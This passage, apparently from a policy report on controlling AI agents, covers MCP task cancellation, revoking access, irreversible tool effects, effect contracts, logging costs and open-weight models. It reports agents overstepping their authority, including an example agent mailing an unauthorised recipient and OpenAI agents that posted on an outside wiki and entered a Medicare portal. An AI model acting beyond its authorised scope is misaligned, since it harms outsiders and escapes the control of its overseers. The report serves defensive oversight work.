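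Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an optional extension for long jobs like this, lets a server answer a tool call with a handle, which is a reference to work that it will finish later. The server decides when to return a handle. To stop the job, the deployer has to send the handle back with a request to cancel. A programmers' reference, Model Context Protocol's *Namespace ModelContextProtocol.Extensions.Tasks*, describes this request as a signal of "intent to cancel". The server replies with an empty acknowledgement, which doesn't confirm that the work has stopped.

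The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that the current version has dropped the method for listing tasks. If the handles were stored only in the agent, a deployer that deletes the agent may have no standard way to find the jobs. The deployer should therefore keep its own list of handles outside the agent and, after a halt, check each job until the server reports that it has ended.

Zhou and Zhang explain that how much revoking access helps a deployer depends on how far the action has gone. Revoking access prevents the agent's next read, but it can't cancel a request that a service has already accepted or recall information that somebody has received. Tasks that the agent has handed to other agents are also awkward to halt, because two departments may share a research agent, and a halt in one should end that department's tasks without cutting off the other's. Zhou and Zhang describe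 a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one valid chain of permission still leads to it.

Reversing the damage is harder still. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, finds that very few systems can undo an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools on 20 MCP servers by whether an agent could undo actions taken with them, and put 115 (21.5%) in the most severe class. An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to put it back, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring a file from a saved copy can erase what a colleague has written since.

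The registry's classes are drafts. One of the two authors, using suggestions from an AI model, rated 148 of the tools again and agreed with the original class for only 75. That author moved 67 to a more severe class and six to a milder one, so the original classes may well be too mild overall.

Requiring approval before the riskiest tool calls is still the best protection, but tool providers could also help by reporting the status of each job, recognising duplicates and offering a way to cancel that either works or reports that it failed. A law could fairly easily require this of cloud and payment companies, though it can't make a provider recall an email that has already been sent.

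### When a tool allows more than anyone authorised

Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice. The company's software records this permission correctly, but then issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. If the agent sends something to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential and delivers the message. The agent has exceeded its authority even though every component followed its own rules.

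A safe system has to satisfy a condition that Zhou and Zhang write formally. In words:

everything the controls allow ⊆ everything the user authorised

The symbol means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Controls that allow less than the user authorised only prevent some useful work. In the example, the controls allow the message to Bob, but the user didn't authorise it, so the condition fails.

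A stop rule based on authorised scope depends on how the deployer defines that scope. If the scope is whatever the agent's passwords permit, the rule will almost never trigger. If it is whatever the user would have wanted, both the agent and the engineer reading an alert have to guess, and their guesses may differ.

The user's permission may not be enough. OpenAI's agents were evidently able to post messages on the German wiki they used to coordinate, but no user at OpenAI could give permission on behalf of the wiki's owners. An action on someone else's system should count as within scope only if the owner would allow it too, but most owners have never written a rule about agents.

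An agent can't get missing permissions from text it reads during a task. If the user has already approved Alice as a recipient, the agent can look up her address in a staff directory. But following an instruction in a document to copy in Bob would require new permission from someone with the authority to give it.

As a remedy, Zhou and Zhang suggest effect contracts, which describe what each tool may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. A gateway could compare the contract with the user's permission before the tool runs. But the gateway will miss any effect the provider leaves out, and it will block useful work if the provider lists effects that never happen.

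MCP already lets providers declare a tool's effects in a simple way, by labeling it read-only or destructive. The protocol's specification warns against trusting these labels unless they come from a trustworthy source. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels with their own classifications for 481 tools and found 118 differences. These included 20 tools that the labels would have let through but their classifications would have held for approval. Their classifications are drafts, so some of the differences may be their own mistakes. Providers would probably take more care if they were liable for effects they failed to declare.

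Until contracts are reliable, a deployer could require approval for any action that the agent's written scope doesn't mention and that affects an outsider or can't be undone. The deployer can also avoid some of these questions by choosing a less intrusive plan, such as having the agent analyse customer records on the company's own machines so that it doesn't need permission to send them anywhere.

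### The cost of more records and more rules

A gateway that logs every tool call in a hospital will soon hold patients' letters and test results, and anyone who breaks into it gets them all. The hospital could limit that risk by deleting the contents after 30 days and keeping only the times, tools and agent identifiers, but investigators would then be unable to see the contents if an incident took longer than that to discover. OpenAI took about two months to learn that its agents had entered an Australian Medicare portal.

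Identifiers create a similar conflict. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, a bank, a pharmacy and a dating site can combine what they know about its owner. Using a different identifier for each service would prevent this, and only the deployer could link the identifiers after an incident. But a shared limit requires adding up one owner's payments across services, which the services could no longer do on their own.

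New duties would also burden small tool providers most. If logging, identification and cancellation cost 100,000 dollars a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in 100 million dollars and 20% for one that takes in 500,000. Volunteers who publish free tools might stop. The industry may already depend on too few companies, since 65 of the 76 servers that Sohail reached were on Cloudflare's network, and an outage there could cut off many agents' tools at once. The duties should depend on what a tool can do, so that a payment service, but not a weather service, has to support cancellation.

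Sharing incident data seems the most worthwhile of these proposals. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and 100 companies each run 1,000 tasks a month. Each company would see the fault about once every ten months and probably dismiss it as a fluke, while a shared database would receive ten reports a month. METR has already asked developers to log incidents systematically, and tool providers should take part too because they see effects that developers don't. However, companies will be reluctant to report faults that could lead to fines or lawsuits, and a detailed report can show an attacker what to try.

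### Models that anyone can run

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. The developer then receives no data on how people use those copies and has no user accounts to suspend.

Open models make up a substantial share of use. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where they accounted for about a third of the text processed in late 2025. Those requests went through a company that could have monitored them, but when people run a model on their own machines, nobody else has a record of its reasoning.

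An honest deployer can see more with an open model than with a closed one, because it can inspect the model's internal activity. It also doesn't have to send its customers' data to the developer. Outside researchers can study the model's internal activity too. But a criminal can remove the safety training and run the model without a monitor, and the developer can't choose who downloads it.

After release, tool providers and the owners of other systems are in the best position to stop a dangerous agent, because their limits work no matter which model sends a request. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment without knowing which model sent the request. These checks can't reveal what an agent is planning, and they don't apply to work the agent does entirely on its owner's machines, such as writing malicious software.

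If banks and websites accepted only agents that a well-known company had vouched for, they would shut out people who run harmless agents at home and give large developers another advantage over open models. A service could reasonably let unidentified agents read public pages but require identification before they move money or rent computers.

A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, so it has to exercise nearly all its caution when deciding whether to release. It should test the model with the safety training removed and the strongest available tools attached, and leave a margin for better tools built later.
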